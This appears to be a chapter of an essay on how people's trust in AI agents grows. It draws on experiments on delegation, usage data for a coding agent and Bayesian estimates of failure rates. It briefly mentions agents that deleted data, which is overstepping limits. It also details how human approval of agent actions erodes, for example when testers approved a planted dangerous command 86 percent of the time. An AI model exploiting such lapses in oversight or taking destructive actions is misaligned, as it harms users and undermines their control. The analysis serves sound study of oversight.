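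Keeping control can also make people more willing to use a system without making them better at correcting it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American pupils' marks in a mathematics test. They could take an estimate from an algorithm or another person, and they knew both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

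Participants who could adjust the estimates felt more confident in the final predictions, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The pharmacy's engineer would be in a similar position if nobody told her what happened in the warehouse.

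People may even hand a task to software more readily than to a person. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental market in which a human financial adviser and an algorithmic one posed the same risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made participants less willing to delegate to the human, but not to the algorithm. This difference makes sense if betrayal requires a motive, but an investor loses the same amount either way.

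None of these experiments followed the same users as one model went from advising to acting. Schaap and colleagues, like Sele and Chugunova, put different people in each condition, and each participant made only a few choices. The experiments measured a preference at one moment, but an engineer's trust in a model may build up over months of taking its advice.

### What users of a coding agent allow

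Some of the best data on behaviour come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in people being comfortable with it. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how this changed as users gained experience:

- New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent.
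- New users interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn is a stretch of work between one human message and the next.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* put more weight on the first change, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The two groups may also contain different sorts of people. Those who dislike the agent probably stop using it after a few sessions, so those with hundreds of sessions were likely fairly trusting to begin with.

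Later figures show that many users no longer approved each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. About 43 percent of active command-line users had written a rule such as one allowing every Python command. In practice, such a rule lets the agent run almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or call a hosting company's API. Because the rule looks narrow, these users may have granted more than they realised.

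When Claude Code asked for permission, users agreed 97 percent of the time. We can't conclude much from that figure alone, because if one request in a hundred is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they could refuse.

An Anthropic experiment gives better evidence of how carefully people approve requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

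The testers worked in someone else's test environment and had nothing at stake, so professionals would probably do better with their own live data. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing human approval with the automated check. Still, the 20 percent catch rate in the earlier example of an overloaded engineer no longer looks pessimistic.

Independent evidence is thinner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, found that the autonomy they allowed varied much more between developers than between activities. This suggests that trust doesn't follow risk closely. If it did, the same developer would give an agent much more freedom to write tests than to work on a live database.

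### Complacency or better supervision

These figures could mean that users stop paying attention. The testers refused less often as the requests piled up, much as Tesla drivers looked away from the road after months without trouble. Anthropic acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the step instead. An experienced user lets the agent work and intervenes when it goes wrong, so Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect this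 pattern if people relaxed their supervision because the system was improving.

But another of Anthropic's findings fits this less well. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If users had been responding mainly to the model's ability, the length should have jumped with each new release. Anthropic suggests that users were gradually building trust, as well as attempting larger tasks with an improving product.

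The interruption rate cannot show whether users' trust follows the system's reliability, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Users may also interrupt for unrelated reasons, such as changing their minds about the colour of a button. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that developers who watch and interrupt an agent examine its approval requests less closely. If true, this would complicate the favourable reading.

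I think the experiment with the dangerous commands is stronger evidence against step-by-step approval than against users' good sense. If a tired reviewer catches only one dangerous command in twenty, she loses little protection when she stops reviewing every command. But she benefits only if she uses the freed attention to review the acts that matter. Claude Code's plan mode, which asks her to approve a whole plan at the start, shifts some of her attention to those acts. It might not have saved the insulin, because "remove columns that nothing uses" is a sensible plan, and the mistake was in identifying which columns those were.

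### Fifty harmless successes

Even an attentive user can easily learn the wrong lesson from a good record. Suppose the pharmacy's engineer starts with no opinion about her agent, in the sense that she considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. She then watches it complete *n* acts without a failure. Averaging over the failure rates, weighted by how well each fits what she has seen, gives an estimate of

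**1 / (*n* + 2)**

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which works as if she had seen one success and one failure before she started. After 50 harmless acts, her estimate is 1/52, or 1.9 percent.

That is a reasonable guess if the next act resembles the first 50. But suppose 48 of those 50 were edits she could have undone in a minute, and only two were deletions.

| What she counts | Successes | Estimated failure rate | Highest rate not ruled out (95 percent bound) |
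|---|---|---|---|
| All acts | 50 | 1.9% | 6% |
| Reversible edits | 48 | 2.0% | 6% |
| Deletions | 2 | 25% | 78% |

The 25 percent is mostly her starting assumption, since two deletions have hardly changed it. It is probably too pessimistic, because an agent that edits well is likely to have some idea of what it is deleting. But she cannot work out from the edits how far off the 25 percent is. If she applies the 1.9 percent to deletions, she is treating 48 edits as if they had tested the agent's judgement about what is safe to delete.

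The next 50 acts she watches may not help much. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of the 50 would be irreversible, and she would have to watch about 6,250 actions to see 50 that were. By then she would have a long record of success, but nearly all of it would be on acts where a failure could be undone.

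If a wrong deletion costs $100,000 and one in a thousand deletions is wrong, the expected loss is $100 per deletion. A reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of the errors still saves $13.60 per deletion, more than the $5 that five minutes of her time might cost. If a wrong edit costs $50 to repair and 2 percent of edits are wrong, the same review saves about 14 cents per edit. On cost grounds, too, it makes sense for her to stop reviewing edits long before she stops reviewing deletions, but a single switch for automatic approval ends review of both at once.

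### Errors that surface late

The example depends on the engineer knowing which acts succeeded. That is easier when the model only advises, because she can spot mistakes immediately, before they harm anyone. When the model acts, she may first see a report that the task is complete. A wrong change looks like a success until someone affected by it complains.

Suppose the model handles 100 changes a week and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If it only advises, it makes 600 suggestions in six weeks, of which 12 are wrong, and the engineer catches about eight. Laplace's rule adds 1 to the failures she has seen and 2 to the total, which gives an estimated failure rate of 9/602, or 1.5 percent, close to the true rate. Now suppose the model makes the changes itself and each mistake takes two months to cause a complaint. After six weeks she has seen 600 apparent successes and no failures, so her estimate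 is 1/602, or less than 0.2 percent, a ninth of what it was when the model only advised, even though its true failure rate is the same.

She could shorten the delay by checking what the agent did. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20 percent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The others may still notice errors in the code they review, but if an action leaves no trace in the code, they could miss it until something breaks.

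As in Utah, an advisory AI's clean record may reflect its reviewer's corrections. Before the pharmacy gives the model a login, it should ask the engineer how many bad commands she rejected.

### After a visible failure

When people do see an algorithm fail, they often overreact. Sele and Chugunova contrast their results with experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose participants turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it forecast better than a person. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* gives the common explanation that people expect machines to be perfect, so they take any mistake as proof that the machine is fundamentally inadequate, while they put a human's mistake down to circumstances.

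The same expectation can have the opposite effect. Fenneman and colleagues note that some people who believe machines are perfect pay too little attention to the errors they see. So after the insulin incident, one engineer might abandon the pharmacy's model, while a colleague who had watched the same agent might dismiss the incident as a fluke.

Neither response fits the evidence. If the agent's third deletion is the first to fail, the estimated failure rate for deletions rises from 25 to 40 percent, but the estimate for reversible edits should hardly change. A sensible engineer would remove the agent's permission to delete and let it keep editing. Replit and Amazon did something similar after their agents' deletions by restricting access or adding review while keeping the products.

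### Names, promises and defaults

Users often form an opinion of a system before they use it. In 2019 IIHS, the insurers' research institute, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving only their names. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33 percent or less for each of the other four names, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. The survey recorded only what people said, and drivers who own the car may learn the system's limits, but the result supports NHTSA's complaint that the name "Autopilot" encourages too much trust.

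Promises about performance may matter more than names. Participants in the experiments by Schaap and colleagues never saw the algorithm or the expert at work before choosing. They read that one would earn 21 percent and the other 3 percent, and this influenced them far more than whether they would keep control of their money. A company that advertises a high success rate could likewise persuade customers to give up approval of the system's actions, even if the figure leaves out the acts that can do serious damage.

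Defaults affect behaviour without persuading anyone. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most requests for approval. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. Figures on automatic approval after that date will include many people who never changed the setting. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The pharmacy's engineer would have to know about that advice and switch approvals back on before the agent reached the database.
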